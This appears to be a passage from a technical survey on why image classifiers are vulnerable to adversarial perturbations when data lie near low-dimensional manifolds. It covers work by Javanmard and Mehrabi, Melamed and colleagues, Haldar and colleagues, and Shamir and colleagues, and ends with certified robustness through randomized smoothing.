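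A linear classifier can avoid the extra exposure only by using weights outside V. Suppose the data lie on the line through (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. The weight vector (0.6, 0.8) lies in V, and an ℓ∞ adversary can lower its score by 1.4ε. The weight vector (0, 1.25) gives each point on the line the same score as (0.6, 0.8) does, but the adversary can lower that score by only 1.25ε, which is as much as an on-manifold adversary could. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, every linear classifier on any subspace has a weight vector that limits the adversary in this way. Projection is therefore not always the best defence against ℓ∞ perturbations, which is why the guarantee that projection loses nothing did not extend to tilted subspaces.

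The gain comes with weaker ℓ2 robustness. Because (0, 1.25) is longer than (0.6, 0.8), an ℓ2 adversary can now lower the score by 1.25ε instead of ε. The dependence on the ambient dimension also remains. For a random line, the on-manifold distance still grows almost as fast as √d, and on the all-ones line it equals √d, so leaving the line gives the adversary no advantage.

Other work limits how much the on-manifold adversary can change the k hidden variables that generate an input. By definition, the ambient dimension then does not affect the adversary's reach. Javanmard and Mehrabi describe earlier experiments of this type in which on-manifold adversarial examples behaved like ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved ordinary accuracy.

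### Changes to a few coordinates

Some adversaries can change only a few coordinates, but by any amount. Projection does not protect against them. If a linear classifier puts any weight on a coordinate, an adversary can reverse its output by changing that coordinate enough.

Nonlinear classifiers can do much better and, unlike linear ones, can tolerate more changes on spread-out subspaces than on sparse ones. On the all-ones line, every clean coordinate has the same value, so the median coordinate stays the same after any changes to 1,535 of the 3,072 coordinates. On a coordinate axis, changing one coordinate can replace all the information in the input. In a random k-dimensional subspace, any two distinct points differ in at least d − k + 1 coordinates, with probability one. A learner who knows the subspace can therefore identify the original input after changes to as many as (d − k)/2 coordinates,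 or 1,524 when k = 24, so a large ambient dimension helps the learner. However, this argument assumes noiseless data and unlimited computing time.

Awasthi and colleagues note the same reversal for corrupted training data. A well-known form of robust principal component analysis allows unlimited changes to a small share of the entries and requires the principal components to be spread out. The components should instead be sparse when the changes are small but affect every entry.

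The table compares the adversaries on three lines at d = 3,072. Each entry is the largest ℓ2 distance the adversary can move an input's projection onto the line, using a perturbation of size at most 1 in the stated norm.

| Adversary's limit | Coordinate axis | Random line | All-ones line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 1 | 44 | 55 |
| ℓ∞ norm, on-manifold only | 1 | 15 | 55 |
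| One coordinate, any amount | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

### When the signal grows with the dimension

A factor of √d is harmless if the distance between the classes grows at the same rate. This is realistic for photographs, since the ℓ2 distances between them grow roughly like √d as resolution increases.

The latent-variable model of Javanmard and Mehrabi allows for such growth. An input is x = φ(Wz), where W is the d-by-k matrix from before and φ is applied to each coordinate and has a slope of at least some constant c > 0. The k hidden variables z are Gaussian with mean yμ and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error inverts φ and W to recover z, then checks which side of a hyperplane z is on.

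An adversary with ℓp limit ε, for p at least 2, can shift the recovered z only a limited distance:

1. The perturbation has ℓ2 length at most ε·d^(1/2−1/p).
2. Inverting φ lengthens it by a factor of at most 1/c.
3. Inverting W lengthens it by a factor of at most 1/s, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of W.

The hidden variables therefore move by at most ρ = ε·d^(1/2−1/p)/(cs). The predicted label can change only for inputs whose z is within ρ of the hyperplane. The distance of z from the hyperplane has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the boundary risk is at most 0.4ρ. This risk tends to zero if ε·d^(1/2−1/p)/s tends to zero as d grows, which is the condition in Javanmard and Mehrabi's theorem. They prove a similar theorem for a model in which the probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of the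 hidden variables.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary when the classes are well separated. If μ has length 4 and ρ is 1, the bound on boundary risk is 40%, while the actual boundary risk for two equally likely classes is at most 0.13%. Few inputs are near the hyperplane in that case, and the bound doesn't account for this.

Suppose that φ is the identity and each row of W has length 1, so that every coordinate of x has noise of standard deviation 1. If the singular values of W are all equal, each is √(d/k). For ℓ2, the condition is then that ε must be well below √(d/k), which is 11.3 at d = 3,072 and k = 24. For ℓ∞, the √d in the numerator cancels the √d in the singular value, so ε must be well below 1/√k, or 0.20. For fixed k, increasing the ambient dimension therefore raises the limit on ε only for ℓ2.

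The step from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 in this derivation uses the worst-case factor √d. Replacing it with the ∞→2 norm of the projection onto the column space of W would reduce the factor only slightly in this example. W has equal singular values and rows of equal length, so its column space is spread evenly over the coordinates and the projection's ∞→2 norm is at least 0.8√d.

### Normalisation

Whether a large ambient dimension d seems to help or hurt depends on what we keep fixed as d grows. With equal singular values, the two natural choices are to fix the total size of the data, by giving each column of W length 1, or to fix the size of each coordinate, by giving each row length 1. The table shows how far an adversary can shift the hidden variables in each case.

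| What stays fixed as d grows | Smallest singular value | ℓ2 limit ε | ℓ∞ limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the data | 1 | ε | up to ε√d |
| Size of each coordinate | √(d/k) | ε√(k/d) | up to ε√k |

ℓ∞ perturbations bring back the ambient dimension when the data has a fixed total size. If each coordinate has a fixed size instead, the reach of an ℓ∞ adversary depends only on k, and the reach of an ℓ2 adversary shrinks as the ambient dimension grows. Image experiments with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ radius such as 8/255 are closer to this second case, provided that higher resolution does not add new directions of variation. If it does, k increases as well.

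A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues on data in the unit cube shows how much the choice affects the impression a result gives. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* restates it, suppose that a class has probability density at most U and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. A random input from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

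1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The dimension does not appear in this formula, so with U = 2 and ε = 1 the probability is at least 98.6% in every dimension. If we measure perturbations by the mean squared change per coordinate, γ = ε²/d, the exponent becomes −πdγ, and for fixed γ and U the probability tends to 1 as d grows. Although the bound is the same, this second version suggests that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable.

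The bound also requires the data to have a density with a fixed upper limit U. Data on a lower-dimensional manifold have no such density in the cube, so the theorem does not apply to them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* tested this assumption on the same images at several resolutions and found that the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially as d increased. U must then grow exponentially, which can make the bound vacuous.

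In the same experiments, trained networks became easier to attack at higher resolution, even when distortion was measured per coordinate. Under the latent-variable model, the best classifier would not show this trend. At a fixed γ the ℓ2 radius is √(γd), so the hidden variables shift by √(γd)·√(k/d) = √(γk), which does not depend on d. Either the images gained intrinsic dimensions at higher resolution or the trained networks fell further short of the best classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* leaves open whether the trend comes from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture. It also describes the test by Shafahi and colleagues on enlarged MNIST images as too simple to settle the question.

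### Limits and tests of the latent-variable model

Javanmard and Mehrabi's theorems limit the boundary risk, not the sample size. Robust risk and ordinary error can both be high even when boundary risk is small. In their main simulation the hidden mean μ has length about 1, so even the best classifier has an average ordinary error between 16% and 25%, depending on k.

Low intrinsic dimension does not protect every classifier. In their Proposition 3.2, Javanmard and Mehrabi consider a classifier that outputs the sign of the first coordinate. The adversary only has to change that coordinate, and a change of ε there has size ε in every ℓp norm. At ε = 1 the boundary risk is at least 26%, for any d and k. This is a weak counterexample, however, because the classifier's ordinary error averages 50%. In their set-up, the first coordinate is as likely to indicate the wrong class as the right one.

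Their Theorem 3.4 is more informative because it covers any linear classifier, including accurate ones. Let q be the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies outside the subspace spanned by the columns of W. The condition for a vanishing boundary risk is the same as before, except that ε is multiplied by 1/√(1 − q). The weight vector in the earlier example has a part of length 4 in the subspace and a part of length 16 orthogonal to it, so q is 94% and the multiplier is 4.1. If q approaches 1 as d grows, the guarantee can fail even when the singular values of W grow quickly.

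Adversarial training with an ℓ2 adversary avoids this problem for linear classifiers. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that, for any strictly decreasing loss function, the weight vector with the lowest adversarial training loss has no orthogonal part, because such a part only helps the adversary. The learner therefore does not need to know W.

Javanmard and Mehrabi's simulations are consistent with these results. For the best classifier, they fixed d at 300, varied k from 1 to 300 and averaged over 100 random draws of the model. The boundary risk at ℓ2 radius 1 fell towards zero as d/k rose, as it did at the other radii they tried. For adversarially trained linear classifiers, they used d = 100 and n = 300 training examples, with k from 1 to 100. The boundary risk again fell for four choices of φ, including the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs and so violates the assumption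 about the slope. The theory may therefore be more restrictive than necessary.

Both simulations raise the ratio d/k by lowering k while d stays fixed, and the second uses 300 examples throughout. They support the claim that a small k helps at a given d, but they do not test what happens when d grows and k is constant. Neither measures how the required sample size depends on dimension.

Javanmard and Mehrabi fitted mixtures of factor analysers to the zeros and sixes in MNIST. Each component is a Gaussian that varies mainly within a subspace of chosen dimension, with a little noise in each pixel. They generated 5,000 new images from the fitted models, for which they could compute exactly the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. In one test they took a generated six from each of three models and increased the ℓ2 radius of an attack until this classifier failed. The attack succeeded at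 a radius of 22.6 when the subspaces had dimension 1, at 11 for dimension 10 and at 7 for dimension 100. With the radius fixed at 12, the boundary risk over 1,000 test images fell to about zero as the dimension of the subspaces decreased.

The radius falls as k grows, as the theory predicts, but by less than the √(d/k) rule implies. Each tenfold increase in k should divide the radius by about 3.2, but the radii fell by factors of 2.1 and 1.6. This comparison is only suggestive because it uses one image per model. Javanmard and Mehrabi also attacked the best classifier indirectly, using perturbations computed to fool a separate neural network they had trained. A direct attack might succeed at smaller radii, so the measured boundary risks are lower bounds. The radii are also very large for MNIST, where two images can be at most 28 apart.

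### Optimal boundaries in two norms

Since the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits lead to such different conclusions about dimension, a classifier built for one may do badly under the other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study this with two concentric spheres of radii r₁ and r₂ in d dimensions. In the ℓ2 norm, the decision axis (the surface midway between the classes) is a sphere of radius (r₁ + r₂)/2. The ℓ∞ decision axis has a different shape because an ℓ∞ ball is a cube.

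To find a point on it, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell place a cube on top of the inner sphere so that the bottom face touches the north pole. They enlarge the cube until the upper corners reach the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both spheres in the ℓ∞ norm, so it lies on the ℓ∞ decision axis. Let Δ be half the side of the cube. The upper corners have one coordinate equal to r₁ + 2Δ and d − 1 coordinates of size Δ, so (d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂². The solution is

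Δ = ( √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²)) − 2r₁ ) / (d + 3),

which shrinks like 1/√d. For radii 1 and 3, the ℓ2 decision axis is at distance 1 from both spheres. The ℓ∞ axis comes within 0.93 of the inner sphere at d = 2, within 0.26 at d = 100 and within 0.05 at d = 3,072. A classifier that learned it exactly would lose a factor of about 20 in ℓ2 robustness at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. In an experiment on such spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks for ℓ∞ robustness and found that their ℓ2 robustness declined as d increased.

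The spheres do not support their conclusion that "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms" if robustness means, as they define it, the largest ε at which a classifier is right on the whole tube. For radii 1 and 3, the closest points of the two spheres in the ℓ∞ norm lie on a diagonal, at distance 2/√d, so no classifier can withstand every perturbation of ℓ∞ size above 1/√d. The sphere of radius 2, which is the best ℓ2 boundary, reaches this limit because a perturbation of ℓ∞ size below 1/√d has ℓ2 length below 1. It is therefore also a best ℓ∞ boundary, and a learner does not have to give up any ℓ2 robustness here.

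Two points are enough to show that the conclusion is still right. Let one class be the origin and the other the point b = (1, ½, ½, …, ½). Their ℓ∞ distance is 1, so the best possible ℓ∞ radius is ½. A classifier that achieves it must give b's label to every point within ℓ∞ distance ½ of b, and some of these points are arbitrarily close to (½, 0, …, 0). An ℓ2 perturbation slightly longer than ½ can therefore make the classifier mislabel the origin. The best ℓ2 boundary would withstand perturbations up to half the length of b, which is 13.9 at d = 3,072. Optimal ℓ∞ robustness thus reduces ℓ2 robustness by a factor of about 28, and this factor grows like √d/2. The data have low intrinsic dimension, since they lie on a line. The loss arises because that line is spread over all the coordinates, while the best ℓ∞ classifier depends almost entirely on the first.

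Trained networks show a similar trade-off. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell discuss an evaluation by Schott and colleagues of a network trained on MNIST to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Schott and colleagues described this as overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do, and that the models Schott and colleagues proposed have the same weakness. One had 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 8% under ℓ∞ attacks, and another had 39% under ℓ2 attacks and 77% under ℓ∞ attacks. Robustness in one norm did not carry over to the other in these results, but a boundary that is good in both norms may still exist for MNIST, as it does for the spheres.

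## Why ordinary training leaves off-manifold directions exposed

On data in a subspace V, the averaging classifier and the perceptron keep their weights in V. A neural network usually doesn't, because its training starts from random weights, which have a component orthogonal to V. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that ordinary training never changes this off-manifold component and that an adversary can exploit it.

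### Weights that training never changes

Their network has one layer of m hidden units and outputs the score

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + u_mσ(w_m·x),

where σ(t) is the larger of t and zero. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Each coordinate of each weight vector w_i starts as an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights u_i are +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), trains only the w_i.

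1. On a training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is a multiple of x.
2. Every training input lies in V, so every change to w_i also lies in V.
3. The off-manifold part of w_i therefore keeps its initial value, a random vector of length about √((d − k)/d).
4. Clean inputs have no off-manifold part, so these leftover weights affect neither the training loss nor the accuracy on clean test data.

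A perturbation orthogonal to V does interact with them. At an input x in V, the off-manifold part of the gradient of N is the sum of the leftover weights of the active units (those with w_i·x above zero), each multiplied by u_i. If a of the m units are active, this sum typically has length √(a(d − k)/(md)). Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues gives a lower bound of

√( a(d − k) / (2md) ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16) over the initial weights. With d = 3,072, k = 24 and half the units active, the typical length is 0.70 and the bound is 0.50.

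In 3,072 dimensions, an input with coordinates of size about 1 has length about 55. The logistic loss is below 0.01 at a score of 5, and with a gradient of length 0.70, a perturbation of length about 7 would cancel that score. Melamed and colleagues argue more generally that training effectively stops once the smallest score on the training set reaches about log² d, which is far below √d when d is very large. At d = 3,072, however, log² d is 64, which is larger than √d, so the argument for images depends on actual scores being much smaller than this limit.

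### One perturbation direction for every input

Hidden units switch on and off as the input is perturbed, so a large gradient does not prove that a short perturbation changes the label. Theorem 5.1 handles this by perturbing the input in a particular direction. To lower a positive score, the adversary adds up the leftover weights of all units with negative u_i and subtracts those of all units with positive u_i. The opposite direction raises a negative score.

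Random vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of this sum with one unit's leftover weights is therefore mostly that unit's own squared length, about (d − k)/d. The other units contribute a random term of size about √(m(d − k))/d, which is smaller when the codimension is well above m. The perturbation then raises the input of every negative unit and lowers the input of every positive one, whichever units are active at x. Let a′ be the number of active units whose output weight opposes the current prediction. The theorem shows that the label changes at some length no greater than

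8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a′) · √(d/(d − k)),

with probability at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−(d−k)/16) + d^(−1/2)). Only the length of the perturbation depends on x, so a single direction, with its sign chosen to oppose the prediction, works against every input in V.

The theorem assumes that d − k is at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). This allows only 3 hidden units at codimension 756 and 8 at codimension 3,048, far fewer than practical networks have. Melamed and colleagues describe the assumption as a limitation of their proof technique. The gradient bound in Theorem 4.1 does not need it, and a first-order calculation suggests moving along the common direction can change the prediction at any width. Moving one unit along it changes the score by about a/m on average, so with half the units active, a perturbation of length 2|N(x)| should often be enough. The theorem's bound on the length is much looser, at about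 45|N(x)| when a′ is a quarter of m.

The ambient dimension enters the bound only through √(d/(d − k)). This factor is 1.41 when d is twice k and 1.004 for CIFAR-10 with k = 24. Once d is several times k, adding more empty dimensions hardly changes the ℓ2 guarantee.

### Repairs that need no extra data

The number of training examples n does not appear in either theorem. More clean examples from V cannot change the leftover weights, because the gradient from a clean example has no component in their direction. The failure therefore comes from the training method and does not raise the robust sample complexity.

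One fix is to start training with smaller weights. If the weights' initial standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, Theorem 6.1 bounds the off-manifold gradient by β√(2a(d − k)/m). Setting β = 1/(d√2), which is 78 times smaller than the standard value at d = 3,072, brings the gradient below 1/√d. Reducing a score of 1 to zero would then take a perturbation about as long as the input.

This theorem concerns the gradient at x, but a short argument extends it to points farther from x. The output weights form a vector of length 1 and σ never magnifies a change, so an off-manifold perturbation of length r changes the score by at most r times the largest factor by which the leftover weight matrix stretches a vector. For Gaussian weights, this factor is about β(√m + √(d − k)). With m = d = 3,072, it is 2 at the standard β and 0.025 at the smaller one.

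Weight decay has the same effect gradually. It adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each step of size η multiplies the leftover off-manifold weights by 1 − ηλ. The training data produce no gradient in these directions to offset the shrinkage. In one small experiment, Melamed and colleagues used η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005. At those values, shrinking the off-manifold gradient below 1/√d takes about 44,000 steps when d = 3,072. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with d.

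Projecting the weights onto the span of the training inputs removes the leftover part at once and keeps everything the network has learned.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initialisation and weight decay on 7 points along a line in the plane and on 25 points in a plane in three-dimensional space. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the off-manifold direction. With either change, the boundary was much farther away, and in some runs it was almost at right angles to the data. Five-layer networks with all layers trained behaved similarly.

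A larger experiment used a three-layer network on two data sets: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components. Melamed and colleagues divided the initial first-layer weights by increasing factors, then measured how far projected gradient descent had to move 200 random points to change their predicted labels. Smaller initial weights increased this distance for off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace, as expected from the mechanism. The remaining weakness lies inside the subspace, where the number of examples does matter. The sphere is curved but lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, so the experiment does not test the theory on data that bend through the whole space.

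### Cluster offsets and extra biases

Haldar and colleagues object that the effect of initialisation vanishes if training runs to convergence. On data that the network can fit, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the trained part of the weights grows without limit while the part left over from initialisation stays fixed. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the optimality conditions of a maximum-margin problem, and each w_i is a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs lie in V, each w_i in this limiting direction has no off-manifold part.

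The objection is correct about the limit, but training approaches it very slowly. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks like e^(−score), so the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising it from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation matters in practice, but they look for a cause that would remain after convergence.

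Their data come in q clusters, each with a single label. An input in cluster r is

x = Mz + ζ_r + ω.

Here z is a k-dimensional signal near the cluster's mean, and M is a d-by-k matrix with orthonormal columns. All inputs in a cluster share the offset ζ_r, a random Gaussian vector with standard deviation τ in each of its d coordinates. The noise ω has length at most 1. The cluster means have length √k and are nearly orthogonal to one another. Apart from noise, each cluster lies on a flat k-dimensional surface parallel to those of the other clusters. The off-manifold directions are those orthogonal to the columns of M.

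At convergence, the off-manifold part of each weight vector is a weighted sum of offsets and noise. Its inner product with a clean input is almost the same for every input in a cluster, so it acts like an extra bias, a constant added to the hidden unit's input. Haldar and colleagues call these weights "volatile biases" because an off-manifold perturbation can change their otherwise nearly constant contribution.

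Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the perturbations that are enough to change the network's answer. Let s = τ√(d − k), the typical off-manifold length of an offset, and let p be the share of clusters in the smaller class. Up to constants, the bounds are:

| Direction | ℓ2 length | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | k/(ps√q) | k√(log(d − k)) / (ps√(d − k)) |
| On-manifold | √k/(p√q) | √k/p |

Haldar and colleagues conclude that the gap between d and k causes the vulnerability, but the formulas suggest a different reading. If s stays fixed while d grows, the ℓ2 bound for off-manifold attacks does not change; it falls only if the offsets get longer. The ℓ∞ bound does tend to zero, but mainly because the two norms can differ by a factor of up to √d. The on-manifold ℓ∞ bound stays constant because it allows for an M concentrated on a few coordinates. In simulations with a random M, the ℓ∞ size needed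 for on-manifold attacks also approached zero.

The theorem is asymptotic. It requires q(Δ + 1) to be less than about k/10, where Δ is at least 4.8√k·log k. Even with two clusters, this is possible only if k is above two million, but estimates of k for images are below 40.

### Whether the off-manifold directions are empty

The off-manifold attack in Theorem 4.2 points along the sum of the offsets' off-manifold parts, each multiplied by its cluster's label. This direction carries information about the label, since using it as a linear classifier gives the correct label for every clean input covered by the theorem. For a clean input in cluster r, the score is y_r times the squared off-manifold length of ζ_r, plus cross terms from the other clusters and the noise. The proof requires these extra terms to total less than about a tenth of the main term, so they cannot change the score's sign.

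Together, the off-manifold directions predict the label perfectly, even though Haldar and colleagues draw the offsets without regard to the labels. This is possible because a linear classifier can fit any labelling of a few nearly orthogonal vectors, and test inputs share the offsets of the training clusters. The offsets also lie in the linear span of the data, so projecting onto that span would not remove them.

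The off-manifold information is weak because a small perturbation can cancel it. Suppose k = 100, q = 10 and s = 1, and ignore the cross terms. Canceling the offset signal takes an off-manifold perturbation of length s/√q, about 0.3, and canceling the signal from the cluster means takes one of length √(k/q), about 3.2. A maximum-margin linear classifier weights each signal in proportion to its size, so fooling it takes a perturbation of length 32 off the manifold but only 3.2 on it. If the offsets are ten times longer, either perturbation must have length 6.3. Off-manifold attacks are therefore easiest when the off-manifold directions carry a lot of information, and the vulnerability disappears when the offsets are zero.

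A robust classifier exists for these data. With s = 1, the cluster centres are about 14 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands perturbations of length about 7. It needs only enough examples to locate the ten centres. Theorem 4.2 shows that the trained network's robustness is lower by a factor that grows like √q. This factor depends on the number of clusters, not on the codimension, and more clean examples from the same clusters would not remove it.

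In their main simulation, Haldar and colleagues fixed the intrinsic dimension k at 100, varied the ambient dimension d, and trained networks of 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points. They recorded the attack size that reduced accuracy to 10%. As d grew, the ℓ2 size required for off-manifold attacks fell and then levelled off, and a smaller share of each unrestricted attack lay on the manifold. With d fixed at 2,000, raising k made the networks more robust.

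In repeats of the simulation, making the initial weights 100 times smaller and adding weight decay of 0.1 each improved robustness slightly, but the networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks. At a learning rate of 0.1, 500 steps of this weight decay shrink leftover weights to 0.7% of their initial size. Initialisation can therefore explain little of the vulnerability in the weight-decay run, and the offsets are the likely cause.

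The MNIST experiment with grey borders supports the explanation based on leftover initial weights. The border is identical in every image, so it adds no offset between clusters, and s stays the same. The theory of cluster offsets therefore predicts no change in ℓ2 robustness, yet the networks became less robust at first. Initial weights left on the border could cause this decline, although the networks were convolutional and neither theory covers them exactly.

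### Directions that training learns slowly

Real images probably vary at least slightly in almost every direction. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 principal components contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 250 times smaller than that of the first 216. Gradients still reach the weights in those directions, but only weakly.

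*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) builds a theory around this case. It redefines off-manifold directions as low-variance directions that may still be useful for classification. Its example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak then distinguishes the bird from the insect. In the paper's model, the two classes overlap in the high-variance coordinates and separate completely in the low-variance ones.

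The curvature of the logistic loss in each direction depends on the average squared size of the data in that direction. The direction of greatest curvature limits the step size of gradient descent, so progress is slow in flat directions. If the curvature differs by a factor of 250, learning in the flat direction takes roughly 250 times as many steps. The network can reach 100% accuracy long before its decision boundary has moved to the middle of the gap between the classes. Longer training and second-order methods, which correct for curvature, made networks considerably more robust without training on adversarial examples, although batch normalisation reduced the gain.

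The theory also helps to explain why reducing images to their main principal components has not made networks as robust as the simple account of empty directions would predict. If the discarded directions separate overlapping classes, removing them destroys information. Better optimisation can improve robustness only up to a limit, because where the classes overlap in the high-variance coordinates, inputs of different classes differ only in the low-variance ones, and no classifier can withstand a perturbation longer than half that difference at those points.

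### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) had earlier described the same phenomenon informally. In its account, training first moves the decision boundary close to the image manifold, usually within a few epochs. It then slowly bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The network can fit the labels with very gentle bends because its score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. This steepness also means that every image has an adversarial example a short distance above or below it. The perturbation looks like noise because it does not point towards images of another class.

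Low-dimensional experiments show both phases. Shamir and colleagues trained a network with 4,000 hidden units on points in a horizontal plane halfway up a cube. The boundary first flattened against the plane, then curved below one class and above the other. Every training input has the same vertical coordinate, 0.5, so gradients change the vertical weights, which act as an extra bias in the sense of Haldar and colleagues. If the plane passed through the origin, the network would have to rely on its initial vertical weights.

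On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary was already small before training, fell quickly in the first few epochs, and then fluctuated. The theory of leftover weights predicts the small initial distance, because random initial weights make the score sensitive in all directions.

The main quantitative evidence comes from attacks restricted to lie on or off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Off-manifold attacks were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while on-manifold attacks were several times longer. A network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would produce similar figures, with on-manifold attacks about √(d/k) times as long as unrestricted ones, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

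| Data set | Dimension of fitted manifold | Length of on-manifold attacks relative to unrestricted | Expected for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The main weakness in the evidence is that CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which the network appears to favour off-manifold directions more than chance would. The fitted manifolds are also imprecise. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.9 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions, whereas an unrestricted attack needs a perturbation of length only 0.3. The results still show that the networks are sensitive in thousands of directions in which images hardly vary, but they do not establish the model's explanation, that training creates this sensitivity. Random initial weights could account for much of it.

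Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Weakly informative directions are a possible explanation, because they come from the data and two networks trained on similar data could share them. Leftover weights cannot explain the transfer, because the common direction in Theorem 5.1 depends on one network's random initial weights and would be nearly orthogonal to the corresponding direction in a separately initialised network.

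An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They perturbed images so that a first network misclassified them, then trained a second network on the perturbed images with the wrong labels. The second network still classified many unaltered test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues suppose that the second network's decision boundary lies close to the shifted images and therefore classifies the originals correctly. But a flat boundary halfway between the two shifted classes would fit the training data with twice the margin and would be useless on unaltered images. The result is easier to explain if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the perturbations contain weak signals that also occur in ordinary images.

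### Curved manifolds

Melamed and colleagues leave general manifolds as an open problem, but their existing theorems cover part of it. The proofs assume only that training inputs lie in a linear subspace, so they also apply to a curved manifold whose linear span has dimension k′ < d, with k′ in place of k. Training on a 24-dimensional manifold that spans 200 dimensions still leaves 2,872 directions of CIFAR-10's input space untouched.

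The analysis is harder when the manifold bends through all d dimensions, because a direction orthogonal to it at one point may run along it at another. Training inputs near the second point change the weights in that direction, so no weight keeps its initial value and the proof no longer applies. Whether small off-manifold adversarial perturbations exist then depends on how strongly training in one region affects the network's response in another.

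### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training does reach the leftover weights, because a perturbed input x + v has an off-manifold part and so does the gradient it produces. Suppose the adversary uses an off-manifold perturbation of length ε that points against the correct label, and that no hidden unit switches on or off. A gradient step of size η then shortens the off-manifold gradient by

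η · ε · |L′| · a/m,

where |L′| is the slope of the logistic loss at the perturbed input. The update works like weight decay aimed at the direction the adversary uses. This fits the theorem of Javanmard and Mehrabi that the best linear weights under ℓ2 adversarial training have no part outside the data's subspace.

In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. As off-manifold attacks become harder, the gradient turns towards the manifold. This could explain why adversarial perturbations computed for robust networks often resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues show the deeper dimples in a network trained on points in a plane. They also expect clean accuracy to fall, because a boundary with deeper dimples must turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes.

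*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that perturbations with a large off-manifold part reduce clean accuracy by distorting the decision boundary too much. It adjusts the perturbation limit for each training image according to how much of the perturbation lies along the estimated manifold. When the data lie on a linear subspace, projecting inputs onto it avoids this loss of accuracy. A loss therefore suggests that the manifold is curved, that the discarded directions carry information, or that the training method is inefficient.

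Searching all d directions during training may also be unnecessary. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) constructs perturbations from a network's trained weights, much as in Theorem 5.1, and identifies a small subspace at each input that accounts for most of their effect. Removing this subspace from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.4%.

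## Certified robustness from low-rank representations

Most of the experiments so far measured robustness by attacking a network, but a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail too. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius, changes the prediction. The certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, so robust risk is at most one minus this share. Projecting inputs onto k dimensions can raise certified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations and can avoid part of the √d loss for ℓ∞ perturbations.

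### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g outputs the label that f most often gives to x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has probability p > 1/2, no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

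R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the prediction of g. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. R equals σ if 84% of the noisy copies get the winning label, and 2.3σ if 99% do. When the runner-up label has a known probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large.

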